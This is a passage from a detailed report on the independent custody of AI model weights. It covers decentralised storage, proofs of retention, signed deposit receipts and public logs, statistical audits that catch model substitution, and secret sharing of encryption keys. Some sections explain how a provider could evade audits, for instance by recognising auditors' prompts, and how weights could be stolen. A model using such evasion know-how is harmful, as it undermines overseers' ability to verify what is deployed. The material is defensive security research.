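Filecoin's *Solstice* (2026) concedes that this programme created opportunities for gaming, and reports the argument that its approval had become a weak sign that data was useful. The Solstice reform would abolish the review, give every new sector full rewards, and use payments on the blockchain as the sign of real demand. *Filecoin Network 2026 Overview & Update* (Chan, 2026) reported in September that the network's governance process had accepted the reform, though it hadn't yet been scheduled for an upgrade. The reform wouldn't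 help custodians much, since a payment record doesn't show whether two providers have the same owner.

A group of AI custodians using Filecoin would therefore have to know its providers by name and apply the counting test to them, as it would to any other supplier. The proofs would still be useful, because the counting test could miss a case where five demonstrably independent institutions, which might each want to save money, all rely on one copy.

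### Expiry, penalties and losses

A storage deal on Filecoin runs for a fixed term. Filecoin's *Storage proving* gives a minimum of 180 days and a maximum of 540, as of March 2023. At the maximum, keeping a model for thirty years would take 21 deals in a row, and somebody would have to arrange and pay for each. Companies that build on the network have begun to sell longer terms. Fil One, which launched in June 2026, offers reserved capacity for up to five years.

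A provider that fails an audit has a day to recover before it starts paying a daily fee slightly higher than what the sector would have earned. Filecoin's *Sector Faults* explains that after 42 consecutive days of failure the network removes the sector and charges a termination fee. A provider can also leave early by paying that fee, which is capped at 90 days of the sector's rewards, however valuable the data. Filecoin expects some providers to do this to comply with local laws on content, so a provider that obeyed a government order to delete a model would lose money but wouldn't break the network's rules.

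Filecoin held nearly 1,900 PiB of data in active deals in early 2024, according to Filecoin Foundation's *Deep Dive on Messari's Q1 Filecoin Ecosystem Report* (2024). By the third quarter of 2025 that had fallen about 42%, to 1,110 PiB, according to ChainCatcher's *Messari releases Filecoin Q3 report* (2025). Many smaller providers left in 2025, and MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, linked their departure to stricter operating and collateral requirements.

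These figures don't measure how much data anyone lost. An expired deal that nobody renews lowers the total just as a destroyed disk does, and the client may have other copies. Penalties made up about 99.5% of the $793,000 in network fees that quarter, but providers also pay penalties for faults that they later repair. The public record would be more informative about a particular model, because anyone could see whether the sectors holding it had failed an audit or reached the end of their term.

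The newest Filecoin services still have few paying customers. Chan reports that payments through Filecoin Pay, the network's own payment system, were running at $59,327 a year from 119 payers at the end of August 2026, up from $663 a year in January. These figures exclude private contracts. Providers also earn newly issued FIL, so a fall in its price could drive some of them out even if their customers paid on time.

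Arweave, another public network, is designed to avoid renewals. The user pays once, at upload, and most of the payment goes into an endowment that pays storage operators over time. This can work if storage keeps getting cheaper. If keeping a file costs $1 this year and the cost falls by 0.5% a year, keeping it forever costs $1 ÷ 0.005, or $200, which is the price of 200 years of storage at today's rate. But the endowment is held in Arweave's own cryptocurrency, so it buys less storage if the currency loses value. Also, no named operator has a duty to the user to keep that particular file, as a custodian would.

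### Open weights and secret weights

Public networks suit open-weight models well. Anyone may hold a copy of these models, so it doesn't matter that strangers run the machines, and a public record of the audits is an advantage. The networks can also handle the models' size. Filecoin Foundation's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes an Internet Archive project that has put more than 1 PB of government material on Filecoin, enough for 500 models of 2 TB each. It also mentions a data marketplace, DataHive, that stores model artefacts there.

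A developer who wants to keep a model secret would have to encrypt it before uploading it, because the provider can reverse sealing. People already store encrypted files on Filecoin this way. The developer would have to protect the key for as long as anybody might still have the encrypted copy, which could be much longer than the storage deal. Storage proofs can show that a provider still has a file, but they can't show that a former provider has deleted it. If the key leaked twenty years later, any provider that had kept the encrypted file could read the model. Storing a secret model with a few named custodians under contract would be safer.

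Encryption doesn't interfere with the checks. In Juels and Kaliski's scheme, an auditor can receive the verification keys without the decryption key. They suggest that a lawyer could confirm, without reading certain documents, that the other side in a dispute had archived them. A regulator could check a custodian's encrypted model in the same way. It would also want to know that someone still had the decryption key, and Juels and Kaliski describe earlier work by Shah and colleagues that tests for both the encrypted copy and the key.

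### Should developers prove that they keep old models?

Under a 2026 proposal, an AI developer would register a fingerprint of each of its own models when archiving it, then regularly publish a short proof that it still held the matching file. Developers could start voluntarily, and standards bodies or regulators could adopt the practice later. One aim is to give future AI models a reason to believe that retirement doesn't mean deletion.

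The proposal addresses a weakness in promises like Anthropic's, which is that outsiders can't check them. A developer could no longer delete a retired model, or alter it after registration, without anyone noticing. The proposal also argues that its approach is safer than escrow, in which a third party holds a copy and releases it under agreed conditions, because it creates no new copy. That seems right about theft, and a developer is much more likely to agree to publish a proof than to hand over its weights.

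The cryptographic tools are ready to use, but the developer couldn't adopt the 2007 schemes as they stand, because those assume that whoever checks the file also prepared it. If the developer prepared its own file, it would know the secret keys and could compute valid answers or regenerate the sentinels after deleting the model.

A hash tree avoids this problem because it has no secret key. The developer hashes every block, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left, and publishes it as the fingerprint. To prove that it has a given block, the developer supplies the block and the neighbouring hashes on the way up to the root, about 29 of them for a 2 TB model. Anyone can then check that they produce the published root. Filecoin's daily audits are built on proofs of this kind. A public source of random numbers would have to pick the blocks to test, as in Filecoin, so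 that the developer couldn't choose ones it had kept.

The author's claim that a proof reveals nothing about the model is true only of some designs. A plain hash-tree proof includes the blocks it checks, so weekly proofs of 460 blocks each would publish about 3 GB of weights over thirty years, or 0.15% of the model. The version of provable data possession that anyone can check also reveals some information, because each answer contains a weighted sum of blocks. To avoid this, the developer could register an encrypted copy or use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the data in it. Filecoin already compresses its audits into proofs of this type.

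Even a well-designed proof wouldn't show that the registered file was the model customers used. The author concedes that a developer could register a file of zeros and keep it intact. The proposal relies on an outside auditor to link the fingerprint to the real model.

The proof would not protect the model from loss either. If the developer's only copy were destroyed, the next proof would fail and everyone would learn of the loss, but nobody could restore the model. Because the scheme creates no new copies, it is safer than escrow against theft, but it offers no protection if the developer collapses. A missing proof would also be hard to interpret. The developer might have deleted the model, gone bankrupt or just stopped producing proofs, and without a contract or a law nobody could make it explain.

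The developer would also remain the only holder of the model. It could publish a valid proof every week and still refuse every researcher, court or former customer who asked to use the model.

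## What do custodians sign for, and how would a false deposit be found?

Custodians could compare hashes and demand storage proofs without noticing that a developer had deposited a file of zeros. Signatures can show who vouched for the deposited files and when, but not that the files are the model customers use, so someone has to check that separately.

No group of custodians appears to follow the procedure below for a closed model. Companies already sign models they publish, and public logs record other kinds of signed statements. We infer from these practices that the same methods could be used for custody.

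### One deposit from start to finish

In this invented example, a developer releases a model called Example 4 and sends it to seven custodians. The custodians have agreed to treat a deposit as accepted once five of them have signed receipts.

The developer starts by signing a manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable format. The Open Source Security Foundation, a software-industry group, formalised it in June 2025. The signing program hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes. It stores the signed list in a separate file, so nobody has to change or repackage the model.

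CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, explains why one signature should cover all of a model's files. If each file has its own signature, someone could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and both signatures would still be valid.

Each custodian downloads the files directly from the developer, which takes about four and a half hours for 2 TB at one gigabit per second. It checks the developer's signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If it can decrypt the files, it also runs the restore test. It then signs a receipt that gives the model version, the hash of the manifest, the date and the checks it carried out. The wording of the receipt should show whether the custodian ran the model or only stored the files.

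Custodians could sign receipts with the same tools. The library that implements the OpenSSF format lets the signer use a key on a hardware device, according to its documentation, *Model Signing*. This would help custodians keep their keys off the machines that run the archive software.

An encrypted deposit needs two sets of hashes. One set covers the encrypted files, and every custodian can check it. The other covers the decrypted files and is for comparing them with the files on the developer's servers.

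### The public log

The receipts go into a public append-only log. Its operator can add entries but can't remove any without detection. The log is a hash tree with a receipt at each leaf. From time to time the operator signs a checkpoint, which states the number of entries and the root hash. The operator can then prove that a receipt is in the log, which takes about 20 hashes if there are a million entries. It can also prove that a new checkpoint extends an old one without changing any earlier entry. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard for making signed statements public in this way, for supply chains of any kind.

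A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to regulators and the other to customers. Independent witnesses make this much harder by cosigning the checkpoints. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, each witness keeps a record of the last checkpoint it signed for a log and refuses to sign a new one unless the operator proves that the new one extends the old one. It also refuses if the root hash has changed but the number of entries has not.

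*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) introduces witness cosigning for organisations whose signatures many computers trust, such as those that issue website certificates. The organisation sends each statement to its witnesses, and users' software rejects the statement unless enough of them have cosigned it. A thief who steals the organisation's key therefore can't use it in secret. In tests, more than 8,000 witnesses cosigned a statement in about two seconds, using a method that combines their signatures into one. Seven custodians don't need that method, because attaching separate signatures works well for tens of signers.

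The custodians could also act as witnesses, but they would need a separate key for that role. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* allows a signer to add its own statements, such as that it has copied the whole log, but requires each key to stand for a single set of statements. Otherwise a reader might mistake "I checked the log" for "I hold the model". The specification also recommends that new systems use a type of signature that should withstand quantum computers, which seems sensible for receipts that people may need to check decades later.

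| Signature | What it proves, if nobody has stolen the key | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's, on the manifest | The developer listed exactly these files | That the files work, or are the model customers use |
| Custodian's, on a receipt | The custodian stated that it held these files on that date and made the checks listed | That the statement is true, or that it still has the files |
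| Log operator's, on a checkpoint | The operator committed itself to this list of entries | That everyone sees the same list |
| Witness's, on a checkpoint | The list is consistent with every earlier one this witness has signed | That any entry in it is true |

CoSAI recommends treating every signed statement as a claim by an identifiable party. A reader decides whether to trust that party, then checks the signature, and trusts the party less if the claim proves false. A false deposit with a valid signature would at least be good evidence against the developer.

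### Why five of seven

The developer might sign two different manifests for Example 4, send one to some custodians and the other to the rest, and later produce whichever suited it. The custodians can prevent this by requiring enough receipts.

If two different manifests for the same version each receive receipts from k of the n custodians, at least 2k − n custodians must have signed both, because the two groups have 2k places and there are only n custodians to fill them. With seven custodians and five receipts required, at least three would have to sign both manifests. Two dishonest custodians therefore can't get both accepted, provided that honest custodians never sign two manifests for the same version.

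| Custodians (n) | Receipts required (k) | Smallest overlap | Dishonest custodians who still can't get two manifests accepted | Absent custodians who block acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

A drawback of the five-of-seven rule is that three absent custodians block acceptance, because only four remain. Two custodians can't block it, even by maliciously refusing to sign. This fits the general result, which Syta and colleagues cite, that a group needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f that behave arbitrarily, or seven members to tolerate two.

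The three-of-five rule from the earlier example about approving a release would work poorly for receipts. Two groups of three custodians could have only one member in common, and if that custodian signed both manifests, both could be accepted.

A custodian counts as dishonest here if somebody else controls its key, whatever its staff intend. One software flaw that exposed three custodians' keys would defeat the five-of-seven rule.

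Honest custodians also need reliable records. Before signing a receipt, each should record which manifest it has accepted for that version, as the witness protocol requires for checkpoints. If a custodian restores its records from an old backup, they may lack a recent signature, so it should also search the public log. If the developer finds that it left out the tokenizer, it has to deposit the corrected set under a new version number.

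The arithmetic guarantees at most one accepted manifest for each version number, but a developer could still deposit one model as Example 4 and sell another under the same name.

### Zeros, a weaker model or last year's version

A developer might deposit the wrong model to protect its trade secrets, or because an engineer uploaded the wrong folder. Some substitutes are much easier to spot than others.

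A custodian that can run the deposit will immediately notice if it contains zeros instead of weights, but one that holds only encrypted files won't, because encrypted zeros look as random as encrypted weights. Somebody with the key has to test the deposit before the receipts are much evidence that it contains the model.

If a developer deposited a weaker model than the one it advertised, the model would run and could pass the restore test, because the developer would have recorded the reference answers from the same weaker files. Benchmarks should expose the substitution if the deposited model is much weaker. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on a general-knowledge test of about 63% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and 78% for the one with 70 billion. If the developer advertised the larger model's score and the deposit achieved the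 smaller one's, the custodian would have good reason to question the deposit.

The hardest false deposit to detect is an earlier version of the same model, since its scores and style may be very close to those of the current one. Signing early helps a little. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. If the developer also logged the manifest's hash on launch day, it would have to choose any false files before a dispute arose. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests a signed record for each training checkpoint, naming the previous checkpoint and the training data. An old version would then appear earlier in that chain of records. All these records are still the developer's own claims, but outsiders can test them in three main ways.

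### Hashing the files on the serving machines

An auditor could visit the developer's data centre, choose servers at random, hash the model files on them and compare the results with the manifest. This would show whether those files matched the manifest exactly on that day, and it would detect an earlier version of the model as easily as a file of zeros.

The number of servers an auditor must check depends on what share of them run a model other than the deposited one. If all of them do, checking one is enough. If only 5% do, the auditor must check about 60 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

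Even an honest developer may fail a simple comparison of hashes, because developers often convert a model before serving it, by storing the weights at lower precision or splitting them among accelerators, and this changes the files' hashes. The auditor could repeat the conversion from the deposited files, or the developer could deposit the converted files as well. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes signing a record of each conversion to lower precision, with the hashes before and after and the size of the errors in each layer.

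A dishonest developer could show the auditor only some of its servers, or change the files the next day. It could also keep the right files on disk and load others into memory. For this kind of reason, CoSAI advises users of a model to verify its signature immediately before loading it. An auditor would therefore need to watch servers start up, make some unannounced visits, and run its own hashing program. The auditor would need similar access to any cloud company that serves the model for the developer.

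### Hardware that reports what it loaded

Some processors and accelerators can run software in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The hardware hashes the software and data it loads, then signs a report of the hashes with a key the manufacturer vouches for. A customer can remotely compare the reported hash of the weights with the one in the custodians' manifest.

Cai and colleagues measured how protection affected speed on one Nvidia H100 accelerator running a model with 8 billion weights. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced total output by 2.9%, and the first token of each answer took 16% longer to arrive. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%. A leading closed model needs many accelerators, so the effect on its speed could be different.

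They consider this the most robust defence against a provider that substitutes models in software, but providers would have to adopt it. Customers would need published hashes of the weights, which a manifest supplies, and open-source serving software, so that they could tell what the measured program does. Customers would also have to trust the chip maker instead of the developer. If the chip had a flaw or somebody stole the maker's key, a machine could report one model and run another. An accurate report about one machine is also little help to customers whose requests go to another.

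Sharif, who works for a security vendor, proposes a way to connect the hardware report to each answer. The service would sign every answer with a key, and a separate record would tie that key to the report and a hash of the weights. The proposal was an individual draft that expired on 2 October 2026. Its procedure for a full check covers the signatures and hashes but doesn't include verifying the hardware report. Without that step, the developer could sign one model's answers with a key whose record names another model.

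### Comparing the deposit with the public service

A custodian could also send the same prompts to the public service and the deposited model and compare the answers. This needs no access to the developer's machines, but it gives only statistical evidence of whether the models match.

Comparing outputs for an exact match doesn't work. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services that offered open models, asking for the most likely token each time. None of the answers exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, because of the same hardware and software differences that complicate the restore test.

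They also trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of a compressed version. The classifiers were right between 49% and 52% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier research by others, the same method had been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and 80% accurate for larger and smaller models in one series. So a custodian could probably use it to detect a deposit from another family or a much smaller model, but not a compressed copy of the right one.

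Another test compares the overall pattern of two sets of answers. Cai and colleagues found that when only 20% of the answers came from a compressed version of the model, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. Token probabilities are much more revealing, but many services don't provide them. In March 2025, OpenAI provided them for the top 20 tokens, and Anthropic didn't provide any.

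Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, describe a more sensitive test that uses only the text of the answers. The auditor needs the weights of the model that the service claims to run. Outsiders rarely have those for a closed model, but a custodian that can decrypt its deposit does. The test has five steps:

1. The auditor sends 200 prompts to the service and saves the answers.
2. It feeds each answer to its own copy of the model and records the surprisal of every token, which is −log p, where p is the probability the copy gave that token.
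3. It calculates a score for each answer, z = (S − E) / √V. S is the answer's total surprisal, E is the total the copy would expect, and V is the variance of that total.
4. It adjusts the copy's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, until the scores average about zero. This allows for settings that the service doesn't disclose.
5. It counts the answers with a score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many.

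If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, about one answer in 740 from an honest service would score above 3. Real services also change the output by adding hidden instructions or penalising repetition. Mei and colleagues therefore generated honest answers under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and set the limit high enough that even the worst of them would pass. The resulting limits were between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

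They tried the test on 26 honest services for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then simulated a service that secretly used another model for 10% of requests.

| Claimed model | Model behind 10% of the answers | Detected, answers of up to 30 tokens | Detected, answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
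| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a related model | 89% | 100% |

The previous release was the hardest to detect, which is a problem for custodians worried about an old version. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 prompts and 25% of the answers replaced. Mei and colleagues adapted two older tests and calibrated them in the same way, but neither detected any of the 10% substitutions they tried. These results come from the new test's designers, and nobody else appears to have repeated them.

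A false deposit also differs from the fraud in these experiments because all the service's answers would come from a different model, whereas Mei and colleagues replaced at most a quarter. That should make detection easier, but the temperature adjustment could hide part of the difference by fitting an unusual temperature. A custodian should therefore check whether the fitted temperature matches the one it requested. It could also train a classifier to tell the deposit's answers from the service's, since that method doesn't depend on finding a few odd answers among many normal ones.

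Hidden instructions can cause false alarms. One service that claimed to serve the right model, but openly added its own system prompt, triggered the test in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A custodian testing a chat product would need the system prompt in the deposit. Models that reason privately before answering present a similar problem, because the custodian can't score an answer properly without the text that came before it. Mei and colleagues turned reasoning off for their short-answer tests.

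A dishonest developer could also recognise the custodian's prompts and answer them with the deposited model. Cai and colleagues describe how a service could use this trick to pass benchmark tests. Custodians can make their prompts harder to recognise by using ordinary accounts and everyday questions. They should save the answers while the model is still in service and put a hash of the collection in the public log. The newer test needs only the text, so somebody could run it years later, after the developer has shut the service down.

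At a 5% false-alarm rate, weekly tests of an honest service would produce two or three alarms a year, so an alarm should lead to an inspection rather than an accusation. Tests are cheap enough to run often (Mei and colleagues paid less than 16 cents in API charges for each audit), and an auditor can hash the files on the servers when the results look suspicious.

### No receipts, no deployment

A developer has little reason to collect receipts unless others refuse to use its model without them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes enforcing national registers of frontier models in a similar way. Developers would register a model before deployment, and other companies would have to check that it was registered before using it. Fines, set as a percentage of the developer's annual turnover, would be a secondary measure.

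The proposed registry would record information such as a model's size, training data and test results. It could also require five valid receipts. This would considerably change the proposal, which rules out licensing requirements and is meant to keep the burden on developers low. With a receipt rule, three unavailable custodians could delay a launch.

A large buyer could put the same condition in its contracts. But a buyer that uses a closed model through an API can't hash the weights, so it would learn only that the developer had deposited something.

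A cloud provider that loads the model is in a much better position to find a false deposit. Its software could hash the files immediately before loading them, find the matching manifest, and start the model only if five known custodians had signed receipts for that manifest and the receipts were in the log. The files in use would then have to match the deposited ones, which guards against deposits of zeros, weaker models and old versions. The provider would need receipts for any converted files too.

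Some of the tools for this already exist. CoSAI suggests that platforms that distribute models could reject those with invalid or incomplete signatures. It also reports that Nvidia has signed all of its own models published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. These are publishers' signatures and don't involve custodians.

A strict rule could delay urgent repairs, because a newly trained fix would have to wait for receipts. A developer could still return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did when it reversed the flattering GPT-4o update, because that version would already have receipts. The custodians could allow a provisional launch once the manifest was in the log, with perhaps two weeks to finish their checks. But a developer might then launch a model that the custodians later refused to accept.

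The condition binds a developer only where somebody enforces it. A developer that owns its data centres and sells directly to customers could ignore a cloud provider's rule, and anyone who controls a server can remove the software that checks for receipts. A provider that required receipts might lose business to one that didn't, unless a law applied to both. Even a rule that applied to every cloud company and every buyer would not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

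## Can custodians guard a secret model that none of them can open alone?

A custodian that can decrypt a model could also copy the weights or lose them to a thief. If only the developer can decrypt it, the custodians don't have a usable copy. Secret sharing, a cryptographic method, addresses both problems by dividing the key among the custodians so that, for example, any three of five can open the model but no two can. Organisations already protect encryption keys this way. No developer of a leading closed model appears to have used it to share control of the model with outside institutions, so the design below is inferred from how the method works elsewhere.

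### How to split a number

Cutting the key into pieces would be a poor way to share it among custodians. If three custodians each held a third of a 256-bit key, any two together would have only about 85 bits left to guess, and losing one piece would make the other two useless.

Shamir (1979) set two conditions in *How to Share a Secret* for a better method of splitting a secret into n pieces, now usually called shares. Any k shares must be enough to compute the secret easily, and any k − 1 must leave every possible value of the secret equally likely.

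His method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. Someone who knows only two points on a parabola can't tell where it crosses the vertical axis, because parabolas through those two points cross it at every height. The secret is the height of the crossing, and each custodian receives one other point on the curve.

Suppose that the secret is 42 and that any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. As LibreTexts' *Shamir Secret Sharing* explains, whoever sets up the scheme picks the other numbers in the formula at random, and works with remainders after division by a fixed prime number. With 101 as the prime, and 20 and 3 as the random numbers, the formula is

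f(x) = 42 + 20x + 3x² (mod 101)

Custodian 1 receives f(1), which is 65, and custodian 2 receives f(2), which is 94. For custodian 3 the formula gives 129, which leaves a remainder of 28, so custodian 3 receives 28. Custodians 4 and 5 receive 69 and 15. Anyone with the formula could find the secret by setting x to 0, so whoever set up the scheme then deletes the formula.

To recover the secret, three custodians multiply their shares by fixed numbers that depend only on which three are taking part, and add the results. For custodians 1, 2 and 3 the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1:

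3 × 65 − 3 × 94 + 28 = −59, and −59 + 101 = 42

Custodians 2, 3 and 4 would use 6, −8 and 3. They would get 547, which also leaves a remainder of 42.

If only custodians 1 and 2 conspire, they can work out that the secret equals the third share minus 87. A third share of 28 would make the secret 42, and 29 would make it 43. Every secret from 0 to 100 fits exactly one possible third share, so they have learned nothing about the secret. With a real 256-bit key, the prime has about 78 digits and each share is about as long as the key. A custodian could print its share on paper and put it in a safe.

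Shamir gives the example of a company's signature, which a dishonest executive could forge only with at least two accomplices. He thought such schemes were ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", because a suitable choice of k and n lets a large majority take an action and a large minority block it.

### One encrypted file and five key shares

The developer encrypts the model once, gives every custodian the same encrypted file, and splits only the key among them. Splitting the model itself would waste storage, because each share of a 2 TB model would take up 2 TB. The five shares would also all differ, so the custodians couldn't compare them.

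Because the custodians hold identical encrypted files, they can poll one another and repair damage without opening the model. Encrypting the model separately for each custodian would make the files differ, even with the same key, because encryption programs normally add a new random number each time they run.

The choice of k is a trade-off between theft and loss. Suppose that, over some period, each custodian has a 5% chance of having its key or share stolen and a 10% chance of losing it by accident. Suppose also that these events are independent, and that a thief who gets the key can also get one of the encrypted files. (The percentages are invented.) If all five custodians can read their copies, the chance that at least one copy leaks is

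1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

With a three-of-five key, the thieves need at least three shares. The chance that they get them is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12%

The custodians lose the key if they lose at least three shares. Putting 0.1 and 0.9 in place of 0.05 and 0.95 gives 0.86%.

| Shares needed to open the model | Chance that thieves can open it | Chance that the custodians no longer can |
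|---|---|---|
| 1 (everyone has the whole key) | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three shares is a reasonable choice, since requiring a fourth would reduce a theft risk that is already small and make loss almost ten times as likely. The custodians can also lower the risk of loss below 0.86% by checking their shares regularly and replacing any that are missing, which any three custodians can do together.

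A shared weakness can make exposure much more likely. Suppose all five custodians use the same program to store their shares, and there is a 2% chance that someone finds a flaw in it and steals all five. The chance of exposure then rises from 0.12% to 2.1%, about eighteen times as high. If each custodian's 5% risk came entirely from a supplier they all shared, splitting the key would protect it no better than giving the whole key to one custodian. The counting test of operational independence therefore has to cover the places where the shares are kept as well as the encrypted files.

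### Making the key and renewing the shares

Whoever creates the key knows all of it, at least for a moment. The developer is the natural choice because it already has the weights and learns nothing new from the key. But if the developer keeps the key, a thief who steals it can read any of the five encrypted copies. The developer should delete the key after splitting it, though the custodians cannot confirm that it has.

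A developer might also hand out shares that don't fit together, by mistake or to make the deposit useless. The custodians might not find out until they tried to open the model years later. In verifiable secret sharing, the developer publishes extra values that let each custodian check that its share fits the same formula as the others. This check doesn't confirm that the key opens the right file, so the custodians should also open the model once, soon after the deposit.

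The custodians could also create a pair of keys together. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, while the private key exists only as five shares. The developer encrypts each model with a separate file key, then encrypts that file key with the custodians' public key. To open one model, three custodians each use their share to compute part of the decryption, and the combined parts reveal that model's file key. Nobody assembles the private key, so opening one model doesn't expose the others. The developer still knows each file key when it encrypts the model, so it needs to delete the key afterward.

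Shares become riskier with age, because a thief can collect them one at a time. If each custodian has a 1% chance each year of having its share stolen unnoticed, a thief has an 11.5% chance of holding at least three of the five after thirty years. If the custodians replace their shares every year, the thief has to steal three in the same year, and the chance over thirty years falls to about 0.03%.

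The custodians can renew their shares without rebuilding the key. They make a new random formula whose value at x = 0 is zero, and each adds its own value from that formula to its old share. Adding zero leaves the secret unchanged. With 11x + 6x² as the new formula, the shares in the example change as follows:

| Custodian | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 17 | 82 |
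| 2 | 94 | 46 | 39 |
| 3 | 28 | 87 | 14 |
| 4 | 69 | 39 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | 18 |

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can check that 3 × 82 − 3 × 39 + 14 = 143, which again leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 101. A thief who combines the first two old shares with the third new one gets 28 instead of 42. Each custodian contributes a random formula and they use the sum, so that no single custodian knows all the amounts added.

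Renewal works only if the custodians delete the old shares, because three old ones still reveal the key. Old shares in backups are easy to overlook. Renewal also can't help once someone has the whole key. The custodians could then re-encrypt the model with a new key, but this wouldn't protect any encrypted copy that a thief had already taken.

### When the key comes back together

Splitting the key protects a stored model but not a running one. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that running a model requires full access to its weights. Anyone who controls the machine while the model is running may be able to copy the weights and then use them without any shares of the key.

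The restore test therefore creates a security risk. Suppose that each time a custodian opens the model, there is a 0.1% chance of leaking it (another invented figure). If all five custodians tested their copies every year for thirty years, they would open the model 150 times, with a 14% chance of at least one leak. That is far more than the 0.12% chance of losing the key to thieves.

Because the encrypted copies are identical, one successful joint test shows that all five contain working weights. A joint test every five years would mean six openings in thirty years and a 0.6% chance of a leak. Between tests, each custodian could practise on an open-weight model of similar size to check its staff, machines and software without risking the secret model.

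For the joint test, staff from three custodians could bring their shares to a machine with no network connection, open the model there, run the agreed prompts and wipe the machine while the others watched. They would still have to trust the machine, because a hidden program could copy the key or the weights to a disk that someone removed later. Hardware that reports what software it has loaded would reduce this danger, and could also help auditors check a deposit.

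### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing, released a proposed standard called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). It lets an AI developer send encrypted weights to another organisation's machines and decide which software may decrypt them. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, and Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describe the procedure:

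1. The developer and a "custodian" sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the approved software, with a hash of each version.
2. A machine that wants to run the model asks a key-release service for a random challenge that works only once.
3. The machine's processor signs a report of the software it has loaded. The report includes the challenge and a temporary public key. The policy may require a similar report from the accelerator.
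4. The key-release service checks the signatures, makes sure that the report is fresh and that nobody has revoked the certificates, and compares the software with the approved list.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, so that only that machine can read it.
6. The machine has to renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

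In WCM, "custodian" means whoever runs the key-release service, who may not be independent of the developer. Unlike independent custody, WCM is meant for developers that want to sell a model to a bank or a government without giving up control of the weights. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that "WCM protects the model from the customer." A developer that can refuse renewal can end the customer's use of the model, whereas independent custodians need a copy that works even if the developer objects or no longer exists.

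They could still use the same mechanism, with the five custodians replacing the single key-release service. Each would check the machine's report and, if satisfied, send its share of the key encrypted so that only that machine could read it. The machine would assemble the key only in protected memory, where none of the custodians' staff could see it. Nobody appears to have built this for independent custody.

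Nvidia has published a similar design for its own chips. Its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* requires proof that the approved software is running on approved hardware before the key is released. Under its *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, operators can't log in to the protected machine, and the weights are readable only in that machine's protected memory. Any change to the operating system's core, the drivers or the program that runs the model changes the reported hash, so someone has to approve the new version before it can receive production keys.

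This could be a serious problem for an archive, which will replace all that software many times. If the developer alone could approve new versions and then went out of business, the custodians might have a perfect encrypted copy that no available machine was allowed to open. The custodians should therefore be able to approve new software themselves. They should also keep ordinary key shares on paper, which don't depend on any chip maker.

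The evidence that WCM works is still limited. OPAQUE reported testing the exchange on an Nvidia H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers. The downloadable demonstration runs as one ordinary program, with made-up hardware reports and a placeholder key. According to Pogorelec, its 91 tests check the procedure's logic but skip the accelerator's cryptographic verification. Siddique, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, acknowledges that passing them is not independent certification.

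He also warns that approved software isn't necessarily safe, because someone can still use any function it has for exporting the weights. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* likewise states that its design doesn't protect against flaws in applications. Physical attacks are a greater concern for custodians. A customer or custodian that has the machine in its own building, perhaps for years, is well placed to attempt one. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented such attacks on protected chips, and that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key.

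### The case for destroying dangerous weights

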